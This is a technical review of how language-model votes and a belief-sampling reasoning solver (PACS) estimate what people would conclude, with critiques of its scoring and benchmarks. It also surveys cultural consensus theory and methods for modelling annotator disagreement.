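*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the vote is 8 to 6.

Votes from language models are much further from independent than this calculation requires. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI. The majority label of 100 people counted as the correct answer, so the models were in effect being scored on whether they matched what most people would say. To measure how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used

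$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors. On the MNLI items, this correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could never bring the total above about 2.6.

| Items | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Shortfall from independent voting, in points |
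|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI (abduction) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 |

Even when all nine models gave the same answer on MNLI, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong.

The same thing happens on questions with a factual answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority answer from 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

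### Whose beliefs count

Cotnareanu and colleagues introduce abductive probability as an average over every human being, but their formal definition allows any probability distribution over the people who can settle the question. They don't say which distribution to use, and this choice alone can determine whether a conclusion counts as true.

Suppose that 80% of people in one town would bring a present to the party and 30% of people in another town would. If 60% of the people we count live in the first town, the abductive probability is

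$$0.6\times 0.80 + 0.4\times 0.30 = 0.60,$$

and the guest should bring a present. If only 20% live there, it is

$$0.2\times 0.80 + 0.8\times 0.30 = 0.40,$$

and the guest need not. Nobody in either town has changed their mind.

Counting every human being equally would let people in large countries decide what is polite in small ones. For a question about manners, the people who will be at the party seem a better choice, or at least people from the same community. A system would then need to know where the guest is, and would have fewer people's beliefs to go on. For other questions, the local majority may be the wrong group. If a custom harms outsiders, for instance, it seems unfair to count only the people who practise it. A designer can't work out which population to use through logic, or by sampling more people from the wrong one.

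### What a yes or no hides

A yes-or-no verdict is the same whether 51% or 99% of the population agrees with it. It also doesn't show who disagrees. If the same forty people out of a hundred disagree with the other sixty on every question, no answer ever matches their beliefs, whereas if different people are in the minority on each question, everyone sometimes gets an answer that matches theirs.

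The obvious remedy is to report the share, for example by telling the guest that about 60% of people would bring a present. Owen would then learn that he is in the minority, but that many people agree with him. The definition makes this easy because its formula calculates the share before anyone applies a cut-off.

Reporting the share of profiles that support a conclusion requires a more accurate estimate than reporting whether most do, because the second only requires an estimate on the right side of one half. A small sample can still fail to provide that. If we draw twenty profiles at random from a population in which 60% support the conclusion, there is about a 13% chance that most of the twenty won't support it, and a 12% chance of a tie.

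A guest may also need to know how bad each mistake would be, as well as how many hosts want a present. Suppose that 40% of hosts would be hurt if a guest came without a present, while the other 60% would be slightly embarrassed to receive one. If hurting a host is five times as bad as embarrassing one, the expected harm is $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ without a present and $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ with one. The guest should therefore bring a present, even though most hosts would rather not have one.

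## Experiments with a solver that samples belief profiles

To calculate an abductive probability directly, researchers would have to interview a random sample of people about their beliefs. Cotnareanu and colleagues use a language model to generate the beliefs instead. Their algorithm, Probabilistic Abductive CommonSense (PACS), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It treats each chain of generated beliefs as the part of one person's belief profile that settles the question. If most chains end in "true", PACS answers "true".

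### How PACS builds and ranks chains of beliefs

PACS first has the language model translate the question into logic. If the solver finds that the stated premises don't settle the question, the model proposes a belief, such as Ruth's rule, in English and then in logic. PACS scores several proposals and keeps the few with the best scores. The model then proposes several ways to continue each one, and the process repeats. Whenever the model writes a final answer, PACS saves the whole chain. The search ends at a time limit, and each saved chain gets one vote.

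This is close to beam search, a standard method that extends several partial solutions at once and drops the weakest at each step. Beam search usually returns the single best solution, whereas PACS takes a vote across all finished chains.

The score favours beliefs that bring a chain closer to an answer. Suppose the problem contains $v$ simple statements, and the premises and beliefs so far settle $b$ of them. Let $N$ be the number of possible worlds, meaning combinations of true and false that still fit. The score is

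$$N \times (v - b) + 1,$$

and lower is better.

In the birthday question, the premises settle three of the four simple statements and leave two possible worlds, so the score starts at $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. The table shows how four proposals would affect the score.

| Proposed belief | Possible worlds | Unsettled statements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ruth's rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
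| Owen's rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The host would like a present | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Guests should bring a present if the host is a close friend | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Ruth's rule and Owen's rule score equally well because each settles the question at once. The belief that the host would like a present adds a fifth statement and settles that statement, but the guest still needs a second belief about whether to bring what the host would like. The last proposal scores worst because it raises a new question, whether the host is a close friend, without answering it. A new unsettled statement can double the number of possible worlds, so the score strongly discourages thoughts that make the answer depend on something still unknown.

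Taken literally, the formula also rewards contradictions. A belief that contradicts the premises leaves no possible worlds, so it scores 1, the same as a belief that settles everything. In the problem where Fido is a tiger or a cat, the belief that Fido is a dog would score 1. A program therefore has to reject contradictory beliefs before ranking the rest.

Cotnareanu and colleagues derive the score from the number of further steps a chain will need. In the worst case each step settles only one statement, so the chain needs $v-b$ steps to settle them all and about one more to finish. They treat all possible worlds as equally likely and add up the steps over them. Taking the average instead would have cancelled $N$ and left $v-b+1$. Their sum is still a valid upper limit on the expected number of steps, but a looser one. Counting the worlds can still help in practice, because a belief can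 rule out a world without settling any statement. If both whether the host would like a present and whether the guest should bring one are open, there are four worlds and the score is 9. A rule that the first implies the second removes one world and lowers the score to 7, although both statements remain open.

### Accuracy on four tests

Cotnareanu and colleagues ran PACS with two language models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. One of their four tests was FOLIO with some phrases replaced so that a premise linking two terms was missing, as in the tests of ARGOS. They turned CosmosQA and QUAIL, which are multiple-choice reading tests, into true-or-false tests by showing either the correct option or a wrong one. The fourth test, Disamb-QA, is presumably an existing test of what a pronoun refers to.

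The table compares PACS with 20-sample self-consistency, ARGOS and If-Beam, a 2025 beam search that prefers steps whose wording suggests they are new and informative. Brackets show the published confidence intervals.

| Test | Language model | PACS | Self-consistency | ARGOS | If-Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 8B | 82% (79–85) | 71% (67–75) | 78% (75–81) | 74% (70–78) |
| CosmosQA | 8B | 82% (78–85) | 80% (76–83) | 82% (78–85) | 82% (78–85) |
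| QUAIL | 8B | 80% (76–84) | 70% (66–74) | 73% (69–77) | 74% (70–78) |
| Disamb-QA | 8B | 88% (83–93) | 81% (74–86) | 80% (74–86) | 72% (65–78) |
| FOLIO | 70B | 88% (85–91) | 77% | 80% | 78% |
| CosmosQA | 70B | 91% (88–93) | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| QUAIL | 70B | 84% (81–87) | 75% | 80% | 82% |
| Disamb-QA | 70B | 93% (89–96) | 92% | 83% | 88% |

PACS beat self-consistency by about ten points on FOLIO and QUAIL with both models. On CosmosQA it was only one or two points ahead, and with the small model it tied with ARGOS and If-Beam. On Disamb-QA its lead over self-consistency was seven points with the small model and one with the large model. Cotnareanu and colleagues attribute the weak result on CosmosQA to simpler questions, which need fewer steps, and to more frequent mistakes in translating thoughts into logic.

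The intervals for FOLIO may be too narrow. In January, Cotnareanu and colleagues described an altered version of FOLIO with only 108 questions. The May paper doesn't give the size of its test, but it reports the same small-model scores as in January for self-consistency and several other methods, which suggests that it used the same questions. With 108 questions, a 95% interval around 82% would run from about 74% to 88%. The four-point lead over ARGOS would then be about four questions. The lead over self-consistency would be about twelve questions, which is harder to attribute to chance. Because all the methods answered the same questions, counting those on which two methods differed would be more informative than comparing separate intervals.

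PACS also did well against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-OSS-120B scored 82% on FOLIO and 80% on QUAIL with self-consistency. PACS matched both scores with Llama 3 8B and got 88% and 84% with Llama 3.3 70B. These scores are impressive for models of that size, but much stronger models have come out since, and these tests don't show whether PACS would improve them. Cotnareanu and colleagues acknowledge that PACS is hard to use with reasoning models, because these tend to outline a whole argument before writing its first step.

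### Better search or a better account of disagreement

PACS's lead over self-consistency is mainly evidence for its way of searching for chains, although Cotnareanu and colleagues take these results as support for their account of common sense. They describe self-consistency as another way to estimate abductive probability, in which each of the 20 answers is a sample from the same population of reasoners. On this description, self-consistency already allows people to disagree and counts their conclusions, and PACS differs in how it finds the chains.

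PACS may also have other advantages over the methods it was compared with. Cotnareanu and colleagues gave PACS and If-Beam the same number of samples per step and kept the same number of partial chains. They didn't do the same for self-consistency, so PACS may have generated more text per question than self-consistency did. The comparison with If-Beam doesn't isolate the effect of the score either, because PACS also takes a vote over all its finished chains. Running PACS with randomly chosen proposals, or with a vote but no score, would help separate these effects.

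They also measured how often none of a method's chains gave the correct answer. With the small model, the figures were:

| Test | PACS | Self-consistency | If-Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 3% | 6% | 16% |
| CosmosQA | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| QUAIL | 2% | 4% | 21% |

They see the low figures for PACS as a natural result of allowing for varied beliefs. But 20 coin tosses would miss the correct answer to a true-or-false question only about once in a million times, so a method can do well on this measure even if its answers aren't based on plausible beliefs.

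The figures also suggest that most of PACS's 11-point gain on FOLIO comes from more of the chains agreeing with the reference label. Self-consistency got 29% of the questions wrong. It never produced the correct answer in 6% of all questions, and in the other 23% the correct answer appeared but didn't win. With PACS, the correct answer appeared but didn't win in 15% of questions. Only about three points of the gain come from producing correct answers that self-consistency missed altogether.

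A single FOLIO problem that Cotnareanu and colleagues examined in detail supports the same conclusion. When they had Llama generate three continuations of every thought, without discarding any, some chains reached the correct answer and others did not. The scores of correct and incorrect chains followed similar patterns. When they used PACS to choose which thoughts to continue, all the finished chains gave the correct answer. They present this as PACS removing the model's errors. That may well be right, but a method for representing disagreement should keep chains that reflect the views of people who disagree. We would need to know how people answer the question to tell whether PACS removed errors or opinions.

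PACS also found shorter chains than If-Beam, averaging 4.6 steps on FOLIO compared with 6.7. Cotnareanu and colleagues argue that a model is more likely to guess as a chain gets longer. In their example, two chains are nearly identical until one takes an unhelpful third step, and the model then jumps to the wrong answer. Shorter chains may therefore improve accuracy even on questions everyone agrees on.

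### What the reference labels can detect

No one collected people's belief profiles for any of the four tests. Each question has one reference label, so the tests can't distinguish a PACS estimate that 55% of people would answer "true" from an estimate of 95%, or show whether either is right.

The altered FOLIO questions have a further problem. In the paper's example, an annotator changes "professor" to "teacher" in part of a problem, and the missing premise is that

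$$\forall x\; \text{professor}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{teacher}(x).$$

In words, all professors are teachers and all teachers are professors. Few people would call a primary-school teacher a professor, at least in English, and some professors only do research. Suppose that in the original problem, every professor has an office and Ana is a professor. If Ana is a teacher in the altered version, the answer that she has an office is still labelled correct, but someone who doesn't believe that all teachers are professors would answer that we can't tell.

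Abductive probability leaves out people who can't answer, so the abductive probability that Ana has an office is 100% even if only 10% of people accept the link. A missing link between two words is therefore a poor test of disagreement, because people who reject the link usually have no answer, whereas Owen's rule leads to the opposite answer from Ruth's.

Turning multiple-choice questions into true-or-false ones causes a different problem, because a wrong option only has to be less plausible than the correct one. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, using COPA, a test where people choose the more plausible of two effects. One question describes a drought and asks whether the crops perished or the water became contaminated. COPA's designers made both options at least slightly plausible, and when people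 rated each one separately, many ratings fell between very unlikely and very likely. If researchers label the contaminated water "false", someone who thinks it quite likely is marked wrong despite making no mistake. CosmosQA and QUAIL may also include questions like this.

### When the quickest chains win

The early-stopping proof allows a fixed rule to choose the next topic but requires the answer to be drawn at random. In PACS, the language model proposes a topic and an opinion about it together. PACS keeps the proposals that score best, so the opinion affects which chains survive. In a plain-language summary, Cotnareanu and colleagues describe this as sampling chains by how efficiently they reach a conclusion rather than uniformly.

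This could distort the result. Suppose that sixty of a hundred guests would bring a present because they believe that the host would like one and that guests should bring what the host would like. The other forty share Owen's rule. If the language model reproduces these proportions perfectly, its first proposal is "the host would like a present" 60% of the time, with a score of 3, and Owen's rule 40% of the time, with a score of 1. PACS keeps the best two proposals, and each leads to one vote.

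| First thoughts sampled | Both votes "yes" | One vote each | Both votes "no" | Average share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no selection) | 36% | 48% | 16% | 60% |
| 4 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 30% |
| 8 | 2% | 9% | 89% | 6% |

Without selection, the average share is correct. With eight proposals, PACS would nearly always answer "no", even though most guests would say "yes" and the model has the exact number. Generating more proposals makes the problem worse, because Owen's rule is then more likely to fill both places.

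The distortion depends on whether one answer takes fewer steps than the other. If all the guests who favour presents held Ruth's one-step rule, both sides would score 1 and the selection wouldn't favour either. We don't know how often the two answers to a real question take a different number of steps. The paper doesn't give the number of thoughts PACS samples or keeps at each step, so we can't estimate the size of the effect in the published tests. It mentions code on GitHub, but neither the code nor the conference's reviews seem to be publicly available as of December 2026.

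One remedy would be to use the score only to choose a topic. PACS could average the score over the possible opinions on each topic, pick the topic with the best average, and draw one opinion on it at random. This would follow the proof more closely, but it would probably take more computation, since PACS saves computation by having many chains share their first steps.

### Whether each chain counts as a person

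Sharing steps causes another problem. Several finished chains may begin with the same belief, so they are more like one person explaining an answer in several ways than like several people. If the answers of 20 chains had an average correlation of 0.3, they would be worth only

$$\frac{20}{1 + 19 \times 0.3} \approx 3$$

independent ones, by the formula Kohli used for panels of models. When 60% of people would say "true", a majority of three independent people says so only about 65% of the time.

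At the same level of support, even 20 independent profiles produce a strict majority for "true" only about 76% of the time. Raising this to 95% would take about 65 profiles, or about 270 if actual support were 55%. These figures assume a perfect sampler. If a language model produces Ruth's rule 99% of the time, which is quite possible given the narrow range of many models' answers, more samples will only make its wrong estimate more precise.

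A chain may also not settle the question logically, because PACS saves it as soon as the language model gives a final answer, even if the solver would not yet have reached a conclusion. The chain's vote then comes from the model's judgment, and the proof no longer applies.

The definition also requires people who reason without mistakes, which language models don't always do. In January, Cotnareanu and colleagues checked ordinary chains of reasoning that Llama 3 8B had produced for FOLIO. Among the chains with the correct answer, they judged the reasoning sound in 72%. The chains in PACS are different and may be better, but some of its disagreements probably come from mistakes rather than differences in belief. This could also explain its accuracy, because if the search removes chains with mistakes, the remaining votes will be more accurate even when the chains don't resemble any group of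 people.

### Limits that the paper acknowledges

One of the two main limitations that Cotnareanu and colleagues name is the assumption that all possible worlds are equally likely, which they call "clearly an unrealistic model". They suggest that a language model might estimate the probabilities instead. In the birthday question, the assumption makes bringing a present and not bringing one equally likely until a belief settles the matter, whatever people usually do. This affects how the search ranks chains. Better estimates could improve the ranking, but they wouldn't justify dropping a belief because it takes longer to reach an answer.

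The second limitation is that Llama has to translate every thought into logic as it goes along, and often makes mistakes. Other researchers have found the same weakness in similar systems. *Prove What You Can* (2026), a paper on combining language models with theorem provers, explains that one wrongly translated "all" or "some" can make a whole solver program fail. It proposes checking each step of an argument separately against the premises that step cites. PACS is partly protected because the language model can still give the right final answer in English, but a bad translation can make PACS rank a good thought too low.

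The paper's own example of a PACS chain contains a translation that changes the problem. A parent doesn't walk a girl to the bus stop, and the question is whether this is because she is old enough to go with her friends. The translated premises include the statement that she walks out alone. The proposed explanation becomes

$$\text{old enough} \rightarrow \text{walks out alone}.$$

In classical logic, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its second part is true. The stated premise therefore already entails this statement, and the solver could answer "true" without any beliefs about children. It could also answer "true" if the proposed reason were that she had a red coat. The model still adds beliefs about independence and growing older, which the answer doesn't need. The translation also omits part of the meaning of "because", which is that one thing explains another.

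*CPUNeSy* (2026) points out a related risk, which is that systems of this kind trust a premise once a language model has written it in logic, without checking whether the source supports it. It proposes checking each premise against the source before the solver can use it. This would work for the translation of the invitation but not for Ruth's rule, which the invitation doesn't mention. A system like PACS would need to distinguish the two kinds of premise, checking the translated ones against the text and the beliefs against what people think.

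### Repeated answers from newer models

There seem to be no published tests of PACS on the strongest models of 2026. Some later work on abduction keeps the older approach. In *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to find missing information, one prompt requires the model to output exactly one fact that would make a statement provable or disprovable, so the model can't report that different people would supply different facts.

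Research on newer models bears on whether repeated answers can stand in for people. Kamath and colleagues split 105 COPA questions into 210 inferences, such as from "There was an accident on the highway" to "Traffic was worse than usual". Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was, from 0 to 100. When new people rated 30 of the inferences, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the originals.

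The researchers then collected 30 ratings per inference from each of eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models came close to people's ratings when people agreed that a conclusion was very likely or very unlikely. They did worse on conclusions between these extremes, where people also disagreed most, and they rarely gave intermediate ratings. Gemini 3's answers varied less than people's on all 210 inferences, and the other models' answers almost never varied more than people's.

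Attempts to make the models' ratings more varied had little success. Giving the models personas had a limited effect, and raising the temperature often made them produce endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's. Combining all the models brought the ratings closer to people's but still left a gap. In a follow-up test on 30 inferences, increasing the amount of reasoning never significantly changed a model's median rating.

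However, the models' written reasoning contained more variety than their ratings. Kamath and colleagues read 100 samples and found explicit alternatives in 90 of them. For a flat bicycle tyre, for example, Kimi K2's reasoning included the owner pumping it up, replacing it, taking it to a shop or doing nothing. A method that branches at each thought, as PACS does, might turn these alternatives into separate chains, but it would still need an estimate of how many people hold the beliefs behind each one.

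Kamath and colleagues also found no sign that people's ratings of these inferences split into two opposing camps, like Ruth and Owen. The ratings for every inference were consistent with a single cluster, though with fewer than 31 ratings per inference, the statistical test could easily have missed a modest second group. But many everyday disagreements may be differences of degree, with one person thinking a conclusion 60% likely and another 80%. PACS would count both as "true", and it can't represent someone who finds a conclusion merely likely, because it requires beliefs to entail an answer.

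### How to test the central claim

A direct test would compare the share of PACS chains that end in "true" with the share of people who say "true". Researchers could do this without paying for a new survey by running PACS on the inferences that Kamath and colleagues already have ratings for, and counting each rating above 50 as "true". With about 28 people per inference, though, the measured share of people would typically be off by about nine percentage points if 60% of the whole population would say "true".

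A larger study could use 300 questions that people have asked chatbots, including some that people agree on and some that deeply divide them. If 1,500 people answered 40 questions each, every question would get 200 answers, and the typical error on a 60% share would fall to about 3.5 percentage points. People should be able to answer "true", "false" or "I can't tell", and some should answer again a few weeks later so that researchers can estimate how many answers are slips.

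The researchers would then estimate the shares in four ways, using the same language model and the same amount of generated text for each: with PACS, with a version of PACS that keeps proposals at random, with self-consistency, and by asking the model for a percentage. They should mainly measure how far the estimated shares are from the real ones, especially on divided questions. If PACS picks the majority answer more often than self-consistency but estimates the shares no better, its advantage comes from search. If the random version estimates the shares better than ordinary PACS, the bias toward quick chains is distorting the estimates.

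The study should also collect people's beliefs, for example by asking them after they answer which beliefs in the PACS chains they hold. The solver could then work out what follows from each person's selection. If it usually reaches the answer that person gave, the beliefs are a plausible explanation of why people disagree. For the birthday question, PACS could correctly predict that 60% of guests would bring a present and still be wrong about their reasons if hardly any of them held the beliefs in its chains.

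## Statistical models that find groups of shared belief in people's answers

A survey of everyday beliefs can record who gave which answers, as well as how many people gave each one. Anthropologists have used such records since the 1980s to work out what a community believes. They usually don't know in advance what the community's answers are or which of the people they interview know the subject well. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) set out cultural consensus theory, which estimates both from how often people agree with each other, without using samples from a language model.

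### Estimating what people know without an answer key

The theory assumes that a community has one shared answer to each question. These answers form the community's answer key, whether or not they are true. The theory also assumes that each person knows a share of the key and guesses the rest, that people answer independently, and that all the questions are equally difficult.

Suppose Ines knows 80% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and Jack knows 50%. They can give the same answer in four ways.

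| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both know the answer | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Ines knows it and Jack guesses right | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Jack knows it and Ines guesses right | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Neither knows it and they make the same guess | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

They should therefore match on 70% of the questions. More generally, if $D_i$ and $D_j$ are the shares that two people know, their match rate is

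$$m_{ij} = D_iD_j + \frac{1 - D_iD_j}{2}.$$

The first term covers the questions to which both people know the answer. On the rest, at least one of them is guessing, so their answers match half the time.

A researcher sees only the match rate and has to work backwards. Rearranging the formula gives $D_iD_j = 2m_{ij} - 1$, which is 0.40 for Ines and Jack. This one number can't show who knows more, but a third person can settle it. If Kim matches Ines on 74% of the questions and Jack on 65%, the other two products are 0.48 and 0.30, so

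$$D_{\text{Ines}}^2 = \frac{0.40 \times 0.48}{0.30} = 0.64.$$

Ines therefore knows 80% of the answers, so Jack knows 50% and Kim 60%. With more people, there are more pairs than unknowns, and a computer finds the values that fit best.

The next step is to estimate the key by giving more weight to people who know more. In an example from Romney and colleagues, someone who knows 80% of the answers says "true" and someone who knows 20% says "false". The probability that the answer in the key is "true" is then 86%.

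One test of the method used 41 students' answers to 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Its estimates of how much each student knew correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on the real answers, and it got 39 of the 40 answers right. The method recovers shared beliefs even when they are mistaken, so it wrongly accepted the claim that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students believed.

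Romney and colleagues call the share of the answer key that a person knows their "cultural competence". The term makes sense for the names of plants or the rules of tennis. But if Ruth's rule about presents were in the key, the model would score Owen's disagreement as ignorance.

### Testing whether there is one key

If everyone shares the same answer key, one number per person is enough to explain how often any two people's answers match. Factor analysis, a standard statistical method, tests this by finding the sets of numbers, called factors, that best reproduce the table of match rates. If there is one shared key, the first factor should be several times as large as the second, and everyone's number on it should be positive.

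Romney and colleagues applied this test to interviews from a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, so they seemed to share an answer key. But when 23 people said whether each disease needed a "hot" or a "cold" remedy, a traditional distinction in the region, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 had negative numbers on the first. The researchers concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about remedies.

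A failed test can also mean that there are two answer keys. In this invented example, five guests say whether they would bring a present to six parties whose invitations don't mention gifts.

| | Friend's birthday | Friend's housewarming | Friend's leaving party | Colleague's birthday | Colleague's housewarming | Colleague's leaving party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | **no** | yes | yes | no | no | no |
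| Ben | yes | yes | yes | no | **yes** | no |
| Clara | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Dev | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Elif | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Ada, Ben and Clara bring presents to friends and not to colleagues, with one exception each for Ada and Ben. Dev and Elif do the opposite, perhaps because they think friends don't need the formality. The majority's answers follow neither rule. They require a present for a friend's housewarming but not for the friend's birthday, which is hard to explain. Requiring a present for only one of a colleague's leaving party and housewarming would be just as hard to explain. None of the five guests gave the same set of answers as the majority. Clara, who follows her group's rule exactly, matches the majority on four questions, while Ada and Ben, who each break the rule once, match it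 on five.

The majority key agrees with 18 of the 30 answers in the table. Two keys, one for each group, agree with 28.

The match rates also show that one answer key is not enough. Clara and Dev disagree on all six questions, while two people who were only guessing would agree on about half. The chance of two guessers disagreeing on all six is 1 in 64, and total disagreement on a longer list of questions would be practically impossible.

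A large first factor can reflect two opposing camps as well as consensus, so the signs of people's numbers on it matter as much as its size. *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) applied the test to 19 United States Senate votes on issues that mattered to the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. The first factor was 25 times as large as the second, which looks like overwhelming consensus, but more than half of the senators had negative numbers on it.

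### Finding several keys

Mueller and Veinott's own method looks for the groups directly. It starts by assigning people to groups at random. It then works out the most likely answers for each group, moves each person to the group whose answers fit theirs best, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Mueller and Veinott run this with different numbers of groups and choose the number that fits best after a penalty for each extra group.

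The method found four groups in the Senate without using party membership. One contained 30 Democrats, two contained only Republicans (39 and 15), and the last had 14 Democrats, one Republican and one independent.

On the Guatemalan data, the model found one group for contagion, as before, but two for remedies. The two groups agreed about 13 of the 27 diseases. On the other 14, one group tended to recommend hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, while the other group did the reverse. This split isn't visible in the original counts. For measles, mumps, rubella and smallpox alike, 13 of the 23 people said that the disease didn't need a cold remedy, which looks like people were unsure about each disease separately.

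The opposite patterns are to be expected, because two groups that disagree on a question with two answers must give opposite ones. If one group's answers follow contagion, the other's must go against it. The analysis did discover that the disputed answers follow contagion at all, but with only 23 people, this result would need repeating before anyone relied on it. Mueller and Veinott also found that group membership was related to age and number of children.

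Anders and Batchelder extended consensus theory itself to several keys in 2012. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, did the same for answers on a sliding scale, and their formula shows why several groups produce several factors. If $T_i$ is the key of person $i$'s group and $\rho$ is a correlation across the questions, then

$$\rho(i,j) = \rho(i,T_i)\;\rho(j,T_j)\;\rho(T_i,T_j).$$

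Suppose two people's answers each have a correlation of 0.8 with their own group's answer key. The correlation between the two people's answers is then 0.64 if they share a key, 0 if their keys are unrelated, and −0.64 if their keys are exact opposites. A model that gives each person a single number can't reproduce all of these patterns.

The extended model estimates each group's answer key, the single group each person belongs to, and how closely that person follows the group's key. It also estimates how difficult each question is and how each person uses the scale, since some people avoid the ends and others lean to one side. The researcher sets the number of groups in advance and then checks whether data simulated from the fitted model have the same factors as the real answers.

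### Predicting answers to questions nobody was asked

These models treat every question as unrelated, so they can't use answers about a friend's birthday to predict answers about a friend's wedding. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, address this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a word, sentence or image, so that similar things get similar numbers. For each group, their model learns a formula that turns an item's embedding into the group's shared answer, which lets it predict that answer for new items. It also estimates the number of groups from the data.

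The new model was tested on 40 sets of ratings. In one, 210 people rated how effective 293 individuals were as leaders. The model learned from the ratings of 235 individuals and predicted the ratings of the other 58. Ordinary consensus theory explained 8% of the variance in the ratings of those 58, the new model explained 31% with a single group, and it explained 35% with several groups. Across all 40 sets, allowing several groups raised the average variance explained from 33% to 41%. The gain varied a lot between sets. For ratings of how funny jokes were, the model found twelve groups but predicted no better than with one.

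Gürkan and Suchow report that none of the 40 sets was best described by a single group, but finding more than one group does not necessarily mean that people hold rival beliefs. The model found two groups in judgments of how old a face looked, though nearly everybody was in one of them. It found five in judgments of hair colour, and people seem unlikely to hold five competing views about that.

The number of groups also depends on which other differences between people the model allows for. When the researchers stopped it from adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings across the scale, it found one group in the leadership data instead of several, and the variance explained fell only from 35% to 31%. When they instead assumed that everyone followed their group's key equally closely, the number of groups rose to ten. Better predictions are a good reason to use several groups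 in a model, but they don't establish that a community is divided into that many groups.

### Predicting the spread, or each person's answer

A model can also learn to predict disagreement without looking for groups. The Learning With Disagreements shared tasks are competitions for such models. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, in which teams could predict the spread of answers to each item, each annotator's answer, or both. The table shows the errors for individual answers. For the two tests with a rating scale, the error is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's, as a share of the whole scale. For the other two, it is the share of wrong predictions.

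| Test | Annotators | Always predicting the most common answer | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (scale) | 872 | 24% | 16% |
| Irony, in nine languages | 506 | 32% | 29% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (scale) | 4 | 36% | 8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 35% | 12% |

The systems did far better on the two tests with four annotators. Each of these annotators had answered all 500 items, which gave the systems plenty to learn from. The annotators had also explained their answers in writing, and the best systems used these explanations. On the irony test, which had hundreds of annotators, only the winning team's system did significantly better than a program that predicted the same answer for everyone.

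The best irony system was typically off by about 21 percentage points when predicting the share of annotators who found a reply ironic, compared with 26 for a program that predicted the same share for every reply. But each reply had only about five annotators. If 70% of all possible annotators would call a reply ironic, a forecast of 70% would still miss the share among five of them by 17 points on average. Much of the system's error may therefore come from having so few annotators.

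All three of the top teams predicted each annotator's answer first and then added up the predictions to get the spread of answers. The second-placed team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*), showed a language model examples of an annotator's past answers, rather than the persona that simulated respondents usually start from. The winning team found that past answers helped a great deal and that age, gender and similar details added almost nothing. Teams that trained smaller models got some benefit from such details, especially nationality and ethnicity.

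Every annotator in the final test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these systems would predict a stranger's answers, which a chatbot would usually have to do. Leonardelli and colleagues name this as a limitation.

### Comparing a population's consensus with that of models

Consensus theory can also separate what a group agrees on from how strongly it agrees. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used it to compare World Values Survey answers from people in ten countries with answers from ten language models. They gave each model six prompts per country, making 60 simulated respondents per country, and estimated separate answer keys for the people and the models.

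On corruption, the two keys matched on 80% of the questions in ethnically diverse countries and 88% in the others, but the models agreed with each other more strongly than people did. On science and technology, the keys matched on only 36% of the questions in the diverse countries and 48% in the others, and the models again agreed with each other more strongly than people did. On happiness, the keys matched on 36% of the questions in the less diverse countries, where the models agreed with each other much less than people did.

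Part of the extra agreement may arise because the researchers set the temperature to 0. A model then always chooses its most probable words, so six slightly different prompts to the same model will often produce nearly the same answers. Their analysis also ignores the signs on the first factor when it scores how closely someone follows the key, so a person who rejects the shared answer to every question can score as high as one who accepts them all. In the Senate, the signs revealed the two camps. Because Pothugunta and Lalor fit a single key to each country, they can't tell whether people there disagree at random or belong to groups with different keys.

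### What each method recovers

| Method | Whether groups exist | What each group believes | How one person's beliefs fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus theory with one key | Detects that one key doesn't fit, but not why | One key for everybody | No |
| Consensus theory with several keys | Yes, but the number depends on the model | Yes, for the questions asked | Only through the person's group |
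| Several keys with embeddings | Yes, with the same problem | Yes, including for new questions | Only through the person's group |
| Predicting the spread of answers | No | No | No |
| Predicting each annotator | Not directly | No | Partly, if the person's past answers are available |

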